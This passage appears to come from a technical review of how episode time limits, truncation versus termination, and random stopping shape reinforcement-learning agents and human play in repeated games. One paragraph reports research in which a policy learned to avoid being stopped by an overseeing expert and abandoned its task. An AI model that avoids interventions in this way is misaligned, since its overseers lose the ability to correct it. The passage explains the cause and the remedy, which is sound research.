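Partial-episode bootstrapping removes the reason to jump in that problem. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, being in the trap is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 points. The target for jumping on the final step is then 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98, while staying is worth 0. Unlike concealment, bootstrapping changes what training optimises, so an agent trained this way gains nothing from knowing when the episode will be cut off.

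This only works if the estimated values are accurate. An agent that has only jumped on the last step has never received a penalty in the trap. If its estimate for the trap started at 0, the target for jumping is 1, and it will keep jumping. Random exploration normally corrects this, because the agent sometimes jumps early and receives the penalty. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions, and suggest starting episodes from varied states. Including the step number in the value estimate can bring the problem back, because no episode continues past step T, so no data would correct the estimate for a state reached at that step.

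### Overtaking, diving and hopping

A known deadline can also make risks worth taking. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue nine places from its exit, and the agent earns a point only if the car reaches it in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of success but a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode.

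Suppose that one place remains, and that a car which neither advances nor crashes stays put. On the last step, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80% of the time, against 50% for waiting. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if necessary succeeds 90% of the time, against 88% for overtaking at once. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The time-aware agent adjusted its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents without a clock learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, which varied from one training run to the next.

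The diving robot was also a time-aware PPO agent, trained with a limit of 300 steps. An otherwise similar agent without a clock did not learn to dive, so hiding the limit prevented the endgame effect here. Hiding it also made training highly unstable when γ was close to 1. With γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

Pardo and colleagues then compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all limited to 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved performance and stability. The agent without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off. They think this happens because, in tasks where a fall ends the episode, a better agent reaches the time limit more often and so receives more of the conflicting updates.

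The robot meant to hop indefinitely was trained with partial-episode bootstrapping in short episodes (200 steps according to the paper's introduction, 300 according to its account of the experiment). It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Standard agents did far worse, including one trained with 1,000-step episodes.

They got a similar result on a task with no natural end, in which the agent pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, but in runs of 1,000 steps the bootstrapped agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

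### What later work confirms and revises

Later work has qualified these 2018 results. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compared design choices across more than 250,000 training runs in five simulated control environments and found that special handling of time limits made no apparent difference. It attributes this to the length of the limits, which were 1,000 steps.

A rough calculation supports this. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, leaving out rewards after the time limit lowers a state's value by more than a tenth only in the last 230 steps or so. That is less than a quarter of a 1,000-step episode but about three quarters of a 300-step one. Hopping for a million steps is also a harder test than performing well in episodes with a 1,000-step limit. Designers can probably ignore the correction when episodes are long compared with the period over which discounted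 rewards matter and the agent only needs to perform within the limit.

Experience replay makes the correction more important. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) studied why soft actor-critic, which relies on replay, had done worse than PPO at training legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They identified recording time limits as failures as one cause. PPO can estimate the value of the last state once, because it uses each step soon after collecting it and then discards it. Soft actor-critic may reuse a step long after the policy and value estimates have changed, so they store the last state and estimate its value again each time. Their version matched PPO on all seven robots they tried, but they also changed the robots' range of movement, the initial policy and the calculation of returns, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the time-limit correction.

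*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives better evidence that recording an end wrongly can change behaviour. It trains a policy while an expert watches and can stop it. In one experiment, the training algorithm recorded each stop as a true end but attached no penalty to it, and the reward for fine-tuning was zero everywhere. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, abandoned its original behaviour, and mostly failed at its task. Ending the episode in itself put the policy at a disadvantage, because it lost everything else the objective would have given it later. The remedy was to record each stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still used the value of the next state.

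Recording the end of an episode wrongly can also mislead designers about how good a policy is. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) studies how to evaluate robot policies from recorded attempts. An evaluation underestimates the policy if it counts every attempt that ran out of time as one that would never have succeeded. Bootstrapping reduces this error too.

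*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a different remedy, which is to run episodes past their nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. If no reward exceeds r_max, then n extra steps leave out at most

r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 point per step, 459 extra steps reduce the possible error to less than 1 point. This takes more simulation, but the designer doesn't have to rely on a value estimate at the cutoff.

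Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, trained agents in which a high-level policy sets a new subgoal every few steps and a low-level policy carries it out. A subgoal's value depends on how many steps remain before the next one replaces it, so they made that number an input to the value estimate. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot must move an object, their method succeeded 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for an established alternative. The variants they tested to find the source of the gain all kept the remaining time as an input, so it is unclear how much that input contributed.

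### How software records the end

An algorithm can choose the correct target only if the environment indicates why an episode ended. For years Gym, a widely used interface between environments and learning algorithms, returned a single flag called "done". A separate field indicated whether a time limit was the cause, but most users overlooked it. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular learning algorithm handled time limits correctly.

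Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags instead, "terminated" and "truncated". The mistake and its correction differ by one word:

- incorrect target: r + γ × (1 − done) × v(s′)
- correct target: r + γ × (1 − terminated) × v(s′)

The developers deliberately chose a change that would break existing programs. They had considered replacements that old code could still read as "done", but that code would have kept running with the same error.

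With the new flags, the designer still has to decide whether a limit is part of the task. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes a deadline that is part of the task as termination, and adds that the agent's observation must then include the time remaining. It classes a practical cut-off imposed from outside as truncation. A limit on the number of tokens a language-model agent may use could be either.

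Even with the correct flag, a program may use the value of the wrong state. Environments often reset automatically when an episode ends, so the next observation already belongs to a new episode. Using its value would treat the new episode as a continuation of the old one. Sabatini and colleagues therefore modified their simulator to return the state before the reset.

Algorithms also collect experience in batches, and a batch can end mid-episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for running these calculations on graphics processors, treats this as a third case, separate from termination and truncation. It uses a future value of zero after a termination and an estimated value after a truncation, and in both cases stops later rewards from affecting earlier episodes. At the edge of a batch, the episode has not ended, so the calculation still includes its estimated future value.

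By 2026, bootstrapping at time limits but not at true ends had become routine for algorithms that use replay, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

### When the episode length gives away the reward

Ending episodes early on success or failure creates a separate problem when an agent has to learn the reward from demonstrations or human feedback. The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, warn that the rule for ending an episode can reveal much of the information about the reward that the agent is supposed to learn.

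In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, the episode ends when the pole falls. An agent can learn to balance the pole from a learned reward that is positive everywhere but otherwise meaningless, because longer episodes earn more. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent learns to get there quickly if the reward is negative everywhere. A method that has learned only the sign of the reward can therefore appear to have learned the task. The developers cite a 2021 result by Kostrikov and colleagues, in which an imitation method reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations.

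They recommend testing such methods only with fixed-length episodes, and by default the library stops with an error if a user tries to train its reward-learning methods on episodes of varying length. The leak arises because the agent's success or failure affects when the episode ends. Random stopping doesn't create this leak if the length is drawn independently of what the agent does, because the length then gives no information about the reward. The library's default check nevertheless applies to variable length in general.

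### Learning a hidden length by counting

A fixed length avoids the reward leak, but an agent with memory, or with an observation that grows over time, may learn the length over many episodes. The Farama Foundation's description of a practical time limit as outside the agent's knowledge, because it is not in the observations, may therefore not always hold. Recurrent networks provide memory by carrying information from one step to the next. Pardo and colleagues point out that a robot without memory may be able to judge the time from the distance it has travelled. If it usually covers about 30 metres before the episode ends, a position of 29 metres is a sign that the end is near.

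Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, showed that a recurrent agent can keep time without outside cues. The agent watched a video one frame at a time and had to mark a fixed interval, for example by choosing a particular action on every fourth frame. It earned a point for each correct mark and lost one for each mistake or omission. Activity in its recurrent network came to oscillate in time with the interval, and one pattern that repeated every four steps accounted for 56% of the variation in that activity. The agent still kept time when the researchers replaced the video with a blank one, so it can't have depended on changes in the picture.

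The earlier *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) found activity that built up over the interval, which is closer to a counter. It also found timing information in an agent without a recurrent network, though in a less straightforward form.

These experiments show that agents can keep time when the reward depends directly on it, but not that an agent will learn a hidden limit of 1,000 steps to gain slightly more on the last one. Pednekar and colleagues used intervals of only two to five steps, and timing was the whole task. An agent is most likely to learn a hidden length when episodes are short, training is long and the final step offers a large gain. In a five-step version of the Last Moment problem, for example, a recurrent agent would only have to count four steps before jumping.

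### Testing whether an agent has learned the length

A designer can look for this by changing the episode length after training. Suppose a hopping robot has trained with a hidden limit of 300 steps. The designer freezes the policy so that it can't learn further, runs it with limits of 300 and 600 steps, and compares its behaviour in the two cases step by step.

| Behaviour in the 600-step runs | Likely explanation |
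|---|---|
| The robot dives just before step 300 | It has learned the old length and is tracking elapsed time |
| The robot dives just before step 600 | Its observations reveal the actual end |
| The robot hops past step 300 and does not dive near step 600 | It has not learned an endgame effect tied to either limit |

If the robot dives near step 300, further runs can show how it keeps count. The designer could clear its recurrent memory at step 100. If the dive moves to about step 400, the count was in the memory. Or the designer could start the robot ten metres further along the track. If it then dives earlier, it was using distance as a clock. Pednekar and colleagues used the same principle with a blank video, which removes the outside cues and leaves only the agent's internal ones.

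The test needs care because everything after step 300 is new to the robot. If it falls at step 350, it may simply have reached a position or speed it never met in training. The most informative comparison is between how it behaves shortly before step 300 and how it behaves in similar states earlier in the run. A second robot trained on episodes of varying length would be a useful control.

A designer might also train a simple predictor to read the step number from the agent's internal activity. Success would show that the agent has information about elapsed time, but not that this information affects its actions. To test that, the designer also needs to change the episode length and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

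## Training with uncertain episode length or no episodes at all

An agent that has learned a hidden episode length by counting steps can benefit from it only because the objective excludes rewards after the last step. Designers can remove that incentive by using an objective with no end. This makes the task a continuing one, with no episodes, and the designer has to decide how to score an endless stream of rewards.

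### Two ways to score an endless task

One option is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards. The other is the average reward, which gives every step the same weight. For a policy π it is

r(π) = lim (1/n) × E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], as n grows without limit.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats average reward as the real goal in a continuing task, and the discount factor as a setting in the algorithm used to maximize it.

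The choice matters when an agent can gain now by using up something it needs later. Suppose the agent manages a fishery. Moderate fishing earns 3 points a step forever. Intensive fishing earns 10 points a step for four steps, but then the stock is gone and the agent earns nothing more. Once intensive fishing starts, the agent can't prevent the collapse.

| Policy | Total over 10 steps | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Average reward per step |
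|---|---|---|---|
| Fish moderately forever | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Fish intensively from the start | 40 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Fish moderately for six steps, then intensively | 58 | 32.3 | 0 |

With a 10-step limit, the best policy is to conserve the stock until step 7 and then strip it, which is an endgame effect. With γ = 0.9 and no last step, this late change in behaviour disappears, but the best policy is to strip the stock immediately, so the fishery collapses sooner. Only the average-reward objective favours conserving the stock throughout.

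A higher discount factor would also save the fishery. Moderate fishing is worth 3/(1 − γ) and intensive fishing 10(1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ), so moderate fishing is better if γ is above about 0.915. At γ = 0.99, moderate fishing is worth 300 points and intensive fishing 39. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, cite a general result that if γ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximizes discounted reward also maximizes average reward. The designer may not know how close γ has to be, because that depends on the task.

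A weakness of average reward is that it ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. An agent that earned nothing for a million steps and then fished moderately forever would still average 3.

### Random lengths as a discount function

A designer who keeps episodes but draws their lengths at random also changes the objective. As with random stopping, the expected weight of a reward at step h is the chance that the length H is at least h:

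γ(h) = P(H ≥ h).

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) uses this to turn any distribution of lengths with a finite mean into an endless task with a general discount function. A policy that can't see the length in advance has the same expected reward in the original task and the endless one. For example, if each length from 8 to 12 is equally likely, rewards have a weight of 1 up to step 8, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over the next four steps, and zero from step 13.

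The value estimates then need a different update target at each step:

r + [γ(h + 1)/γ(h)] × v(s′, h + 1).

The ratio in brackets is the chance that an episode continues after reaching step h. It is constant only under random stopping. Under any other distribution, the best policy can depend on the step number, so an endgame effect can remain. In the fishery, an agent facing episodes of 8 to 12 steps does best to start intensive fishing at step 6, for an average of 53 points. Random stopping with δ = 0.9 has the same mean length of ten steps, but the best policy is to start intensive fishing at step 1.

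Mandal and colleagues used this update to extend UCB-VI, an established learning algorithm that works backwards from a known last step and gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried. Their version has no known last step, so it picks a step after which the weights add up to very little and works backwards from there.

Regret measures the algorithm's performance as the total reward it loses while learning, compared with using the best policy from the start. Under random stopping, regret over T episodes grows no faster than about √T, so halving the average loss per episode takes about four times as many episodes. The guarantee is weaker for longer episodes. Raising the mean length from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the bound by about 32, while the reward at stake in an episode rises only tenfold. Learning is also slower when very long episodes are relatively common. If the chance of reaching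 step h falls as 1/h², the bound grows as T^(2/3), and halving the average loss per episode takes eight times as many episodes.

The agent doesn't need to know the distribution of episode lengths, because it can estimate the distribution from the lengths it has seen. Having to estimate it preserves the √T rate under random stopping, apart from logarithmic factors, but worsens the bound to T^(3/4) in the 1/h² case. All of these guarantees are for tasks small enough that the agent can keep a separate estimate for every state and action.

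The best policy in this comparison can use the distribution of lengths, but not the length of the current episode. Mandal and colleagues also claim that the bound holds against a benchmark given each length in advance, which can't be right in general. In the fishery with lengths of 8 to 12, an agent given each length in advance would always start intensive fishing four steps before the end and average 58 points. That is 5 more than an agent without this information could earn, however long it trained.

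They tested the algorithm on Taxi, a five-by-five grid in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. When episodes stopped at random after an average of 20 steps, the algorithm had lower regret over 100 episodes than versions of UCB-VI that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30 steps. Even the 20-step version, which assumed the correct average, did worse because it planned as if every episode ended at step 20. With some other distributions of episode length, the new algorithm only matched the best fixed-length version.

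### Robots that never restart

Episodes also give the agent a fresh start. Wan and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing all resets from five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained agents with PPO and three algorithms that rely on replay: soft actor-critic (SAC), DDPG and TD3. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run.

All four algorithms usually learned to push an object to a target (Pusher), and TD3 and SAC usually learned to move an arm to a target (Reacher). None of the four learned a reasonable policy in most runs of the tasks that involved swimming, standing a humanoid up from lying down, or running on four legs.

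Wan and colleagues then reset the robot at random, on average once every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The table shows how much the final reward rate improved, measured from the score of a random policy. The table uses the best of the three reset rates, which slightly overstates the benefit of resets.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
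| SpecialAnt (four legs) | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Reacher | n/a | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |

(DDPG did worse than a random policy on Reacher without resets, so a percentage would be meaningless.)

The resets seem to have helped for different reasons in different tasks. In one DDPG run that Wan and colleagues examined, the humanoid stayed close to the floor for a long time. It was physically able to get up, but its exploration was too weak to discover how, and a reset got it out of that position.

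The swimmer had the opposite problem of too much novelty. One of its angles can grow without limit, and in a TD3 run it drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, within the first million steps. The agent kept receiving unfamiliar inputs even though the robot's physical position was not new. Wrapping the angles to between −π and π raised performance by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC, without any resets. A better description of the state can therefore sometimes substitute for resets.

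### When a reset is not an end

In these experiments, the algorithm treats a reset as an ordinary step and continues to count the rewards that follow. This provides fresh starts without an endgame only if resets are rare enough.

Suppose the fishery never ends, but after each step there is a 10% chance that someone restocks it. Restockings are then ten steps apart on average, and an agent that always fishes intensively earns an average of 34.4 points between them, or 3.44 points a step. Moderate fishing earns 3 points a step, so intensive fishing is better even under the average-reward objective. The agent's actions can't affect anything after a restocking, so restocking shortens the effective horizon just as random stopping would. With a 0.1% chance of restocking, intensive fishing earns only 0.04 points a step, and conserving the stock is best again.

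An agent whose own behaviour triggers resets can learn to use them to its advantage. Wan and colleagues compared agents trained on episodic and continuing versions of five locomotion tasks. In both versions, a fall or a flip led to a reset and a 10-point penalty. The episodic agents counted no reward after the reset, so when they fell they also lost everything they would have earned later. The continuing agents lost only the 10 points and the time it took to start moving again.

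When both SAC agents ran for 10,000 steps in the continuing version of the humanoid running task, the one trained on that version earned 8.01 points a step and triggered 164 resets on average, while the one trained on the episodic version earned 6.16 points a step and triggered 1.4 resets. Continuing training had made reckless running worthwhile because it counted reward beyond the end of an episode. In most of the other comparisons, the continuing agent also had more resets and a higher reward rate.

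Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a fall would be outside the simulation, and the designer can include that harm in the reward as a penalty. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the SAC humanoid's resets fell from 215 to 2, while its reward rate before penalties barely changed (7.64 and 7.61). The higher penalty also reduced resets in most other cases, but not all.

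Some situations allow no recovery. MuJoCo's one-legged Hopper can't stand up after a fall, so Wan and colleagues left it out of the tasks without resets, and they gave the four-legged robot a wider range of leg movement so that it could right itself. No algorithm can guarantee a good policy unless the agent can get from every lasting state to every other, because otherwise one early mistake may determine all future rewards. The fishery has this problem too, because an agent learning from scratch in a single endless run has to destroy the stock to discover that intensive fishing does so.

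They also tried letting the agent decide when to reset, which in principle lets it escape from such states. In many cases this worked about as well as fixed reset rules. On the humanoid task, every algorithm did considerably worse, and DDPG's final policy scored lower than a random policy does under fixed reset rules.

### Reward centering

Raising γ makes an agent give more weight to distant rewards, but it also makes learning harder. When Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 across their 15 MuJoCo tasks, performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some of the drops were tiny.

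Naik and colleagues explain part of the difficulty by splitting the value of a state into separate terms:

v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + relative value of s + a small error.

The first term is the same for every state, so it doesn't help choose between actions, but it grows rapidly as γ approaches 1. They illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which moving from A to B earns 3 points and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 point per move. At γ = 0.9 the states are worth 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96 points, and at γ = 0.99 they are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The differences between the states hardly change, but the algorithm now has to detect a gap of about 2 points between values near 100, which a small percentage error in either estimate would hide.

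Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, r̄, from every reward, so the update target becomes r − r̄ + γv(s′). This removes most of the common term, and the three states are worth about 1, −1 and 0 at either discount factor. The simplest choice for r̄ is a running average of past rewards. For algorithms that learn about one policy while following another, Naik and colleagues recommend adjusting r̄ using the same prediction error that updates the values.

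They tested this on a problem in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different value for a limited number of servers. At γ = 0.999, standard Q-learning (a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action) learned values of around 1,434, compared with 0.51 with centering. Only the standard version performed worse as γ approached 1.

Wan and colleagues found smaller but useful gains on larger tasks. Averaged over the 15 MuJoCo tasks, centering improved the average reward during training by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC gain comes almost entirely from the swimmer task, and without that task it averages about 7%.

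Centering, which subtracts the average reward, works best on the problem it was designed for. With SAC on the humanoid running task, raising γ to 0.999 cut performance by 68% without centering and by 9% with it. On HumanoidStandup, where the robot was getting stuck on the floor, performance fell by about half with or without centering, since this doesn't help an agent that never finds a way to stand up.

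Centering is also unsafe if the task really has episodes. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal quickly.

### Why shorter episodes can help

Even with accurate centering, a longer horizon makes the discounted sum of rewards noisier. If each reward contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at γ = 0.99 and 22 at γ = 0.999. If an action changes the sum by a fixed amount, an agent that learns from these sums needs about 95 times as many samples to detect the change at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

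Credit assignment, or working out which actions caused which rewards, gets harder as the horizon grows because hundreds of later actions may also have affected the total reward. Bootstrapping reduces the noise, but information about a delayed consequence then has to pass back through many value estimates, each of which may be wrong.

In *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training schedule for teams of agents. Training starts with short episodes. The algorithm tracks the entropy of the agents' action choices, a measure of how random those choices are, and lengthens the episodes by one step whenever entropy has been falling, up to the length of the original task.

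The method is meant to reduce the time agents spend in dead ends, from which they can no longer reach the goal. The chance that agents have avoided every dead end never rises as an episode continues, so short episodes yield at least as many useful steps as long ones for the same total number of steps. If a team has a 5% chance of entering a dead end on each step, about 61% of the steps in 20-step episodes are useful, compared with 19% in 100-step episodes.

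Yoo and colleagues added the schedule to two standard algorithms for cooperative teams, VDN and QMIX, and tested them on battles in the video game StarCraft II. In easy battles, the win rate reached nearly 100% with or without the schedule, but sooner with it. In two hard battles, QMIX alone almost never won, while QMIX with the schedule won significantly more often. In one of these, a good strategy is to send a few units to lure some of the enemy away. Plain QMIX had learned a failed version of this strategy, in which one unit wandered off without being followed and survived alone after its team had lost. The resulting long episodes filled the training data with steps from a battle the team could no longer win.

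The evidence comes from five runs per battle. In a hunting task with a heavy penalty for attacking prey alone, QMIX failed with or without the schedule. The agents also shared a reward, so they had no reason to defect on each other as an episode ended. Rivals trained on such a schedule could learn early defection during the initial short episodes, unless the algorithm bootstraps at the temporary cutoffs.

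## Laboratory experiments with people

Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether rivals defect as a game nears its end, mostly by having students play for money. The experimenter can announce the rule for ending the game, so players can think about it before they start. Some experiments find much more cooperation under random stopping than when the end is known, while others find no reliable difference. Much of this apparent conflict is explained by how many games each person had already played.

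### Four termination rules side by side

In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 80 students play a prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with ten pairs under each of four termination rules. Each pair played one game. Players earned 800 points each if both cooperated and 350 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the partner 50. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.31.

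All the students knew they would play at least 22 rounds. In the known-end condition, the game stopped there. In the unknown-end condition, the students knew only the minimum, and the game lasted 28 rounds. Under the two random rules, the game continued after round 22 with a probability of either 1/6 or 5/6. The table shows how often players cooperated (the figures for rounds 20 to 22 can be calculated from the other two columns).

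| Termination rule | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known end | 41.8% | 44.2% | 27% |
| Unknown end | 51.1% | 48.7% | 67% |
| Random stopping, δ = 1/6 | 60.0% | 61.8% | 48% |
| Random stopping, δ = 5/6 | 61.3% | 62.4% | 55% |

None of the differences in average cooperation over the 22 rounds was statistically significant. But there were only ten pairs per rule, and they varied widely. Under the known end, one pair cooperated on all 44 possible occasions and another only once. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of replacing the known end with random stopping at δ = 5/6 runs from 16 percentage points less cooperation to 55 points more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a large effect.

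The design also made the ending rules unlikely to affect early play. The expected length was 22 rounds with the known end, 22.2 with δ = 1/6 and 27 with δ = 5/6. Under all three rules, a player in round 5 had at least 17 more rounds to play. In theory, the first two rules should still have led to defection from the start, because 1/6 is below the threshold and backward induction can begin at round 22. But players who don't reason that far back have no reason to play the early rounds differently under the three rules.

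The pattern is clearer in the final rounds. Under the known end, cooperation was significantly lower in each of rounds 20, 21 and 22 than before. Normann and Wallace found no significant fall under the other rules, but with δ = 1/6 cooperation fell by about 14 points in these rounds, close to the 17 points under the known end. This would make sense, since players in round 22 knew it had a five in six chance of being the last. The evidence that concealment prevented an endgame effect is stronger for the unknown end, where cooperation rose.

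The reason for the rise is unclear. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, objects to hidden fixed lengths because the experimenter can't control what players believe about the length. The players also don't know each other's beliefs, which adds a second kind of uncertainty.

Normann and Wallace concluded that experimenters might as well announce a fixed length, which is practical and transparent, and discard the last few rounds if they show an endgame effect. This works only if knowing when the end will come doesn't change how participants behave in earlier rounds.

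### Random and fixed games of the same expected length

Dal Bó tested this with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played up to ten games under each of three settings and never met the same partner twice. He also paired them so that a player's choices in one game could not influence that player's later partners.

In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die decided whether the game continued, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the games had a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths under random stopping. These games control for the possibility that people cooperate more at a higher δ only because the games are longer. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games under each setting.

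| Round | Random, δ = 3/4 | Known, four rounds | Random, δ = 1/2 | Known, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 30.9% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% | 26.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% | 19.9% | – |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% | 12.5% | – |

In the last round of the four-round games, players cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games, where the rate was 9% to 10%. But the known end also reduced cooperation in round 1, when both groups could expect the same number of further rounds, so discarding the last round would not have removed the effect of the termination rule.

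Overestimating the game's length does not explain why players cooperated more under random stopping. In a separate test, about 93% of subjects either correctly estimated or underestimated the length of a randomly ended game.

Dal Bó also varied the payoffs. A lone defector always got 100 points and the partner 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 65 points in one version and 75 in the other, while mutual defection gave 35 and 45. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only when δ is at least about 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, so δ = 1/2 is high enough only in the second. At that δ, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. The two versions produced similar results at δ = 3/4, which is above both thresholds.

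### How experience changes the result

Between the first game and the tenth, cooperation in Dal Bó's experiment fell from 26% to 5% in one-shot games and from 32% to 21% in four-round games. With random stopping at δ = 3/4, it fluctuated but tended to rise, from 40% to 46%. Normann and Wallace's subjects played only once, so they resemble Dal Bó's subjects before this learning.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give this explanation for the earlier null result. They pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices, nearly all from one-shot or randomly ended games. They used these data to estimate how subjects in Roth and Murnighan (1978), the first experiment to use random stopping, would have behaved if they had played more than one game at each δ. The table shows cooperation in the first round.

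| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's actual result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for a seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for a fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The estimated difference between the lowest and highest δ grows from 14 points in the first game to 61 in the fifteenth. Roth and Murnighan's data match the estimate for a first game in the modest effect of δ but not in the overall level, possibly because their subjects played against the experimenter and competed for a prize.

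Engle-Warnick and Slonim compared fixed and random endings in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can keep it or return some. Games either lasted exactly five rounds or continued after each round with probability δ = 0.8, for an average of five rounds. Normann and Wallace cite the experiment as finding that inexperienced players trusted equally under both rules. But Dal Bó and Fréchette report that by the last ten of 50 games, players were more trusting and more trustworthy under random stopping.

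When players know when the game will end, experience usually strengthens the endgame effect. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel pooled experiments on finitely repeated games and found that cooperation in the last round always dropped close to zero. Several other experiments found that the fall near the end became steeper as players gained experience. This pattern is consistent with players adapting to each other's defections one round at a time. The process is slow, though. Players in Dal Bó's four-round games still cooperated more than a fifth of the time in their tenth game, although full backward induction predicts no cooperation.

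Experience under random stopping doesn't always increase cooperation either. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had each subject play between 23 and 77 randomly ended games. When δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, cooperation fell to low levels. In the pooled data, first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game averaged 17% when δ was below the equilibrium threshold and 53% when it was above.

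Cooperation varied widely around the 53% average. It was most common when it was a good choice even for someone unsure of their partner. In settings where a grim trigger is the better reply to a partner equally likely to use a grim trigger or always defect, cooperation in the fifteenth game averaged 63%, compared with 20% in other settings. Some settings that met this stricter condition still had little cooperation, so a random ending with a suitable δ doesn't guarantee cooperation.

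### Averages and final rounds in larger groups

Studies can also reach different results because some report average cooperation and others focus on the last rounds. This matters in public goods games, where each group member chooses how much to keep and how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone.

Tan and Wei compared games of exactly ten rounds with games that stopped at random (δ = 0.9), both in groups of five. Average contributions did not differ significantly, but they fell steeply towards the end only in the fixed-length games. Lugovskyy and colleagues ran 15 games, in groups of two or four, that either lasted five rounds or stopped at random (δ = 0.8). They found no significant overall difference in contributions, although contributions were higher under random stopping in some of the groups of four. Contributions again fell more between the first and last rounds when players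 knew the length.

Average cooperation over a long game can hide an endgame effect, because the last few rounds have little weight in the average. It can also exaggerate the effect of a rule if games differ in length and cooperation declines with time for other reasons. Comparing the same round under each rule, as Dal Bó did, avoids the second problem. Reporting the first and last rounds separately shows whether a rule changed behaviour only at the end or throughout.

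### Guessing when a random game will end

With a constant δ, a player gains nothing by waiting for the right moment to defect. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, found that people try to guess the last round anyway. They had 100 students each play 24 games against a computer program and explained that the program always used a grim trigger, so the students had no reason to fear that it would defect first.

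With these payoffs, the threshold was δ = 0.5, so students should have cooperated throughout when δ was 0.67 or 0.7 and defected throughout at the four lower values. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. But cooperation also fell as a game went on. After accounting for δ and any earlier defection, it was about 12 percentage points lower in round 3 than in round 1, and about 18 points lower in round 4.

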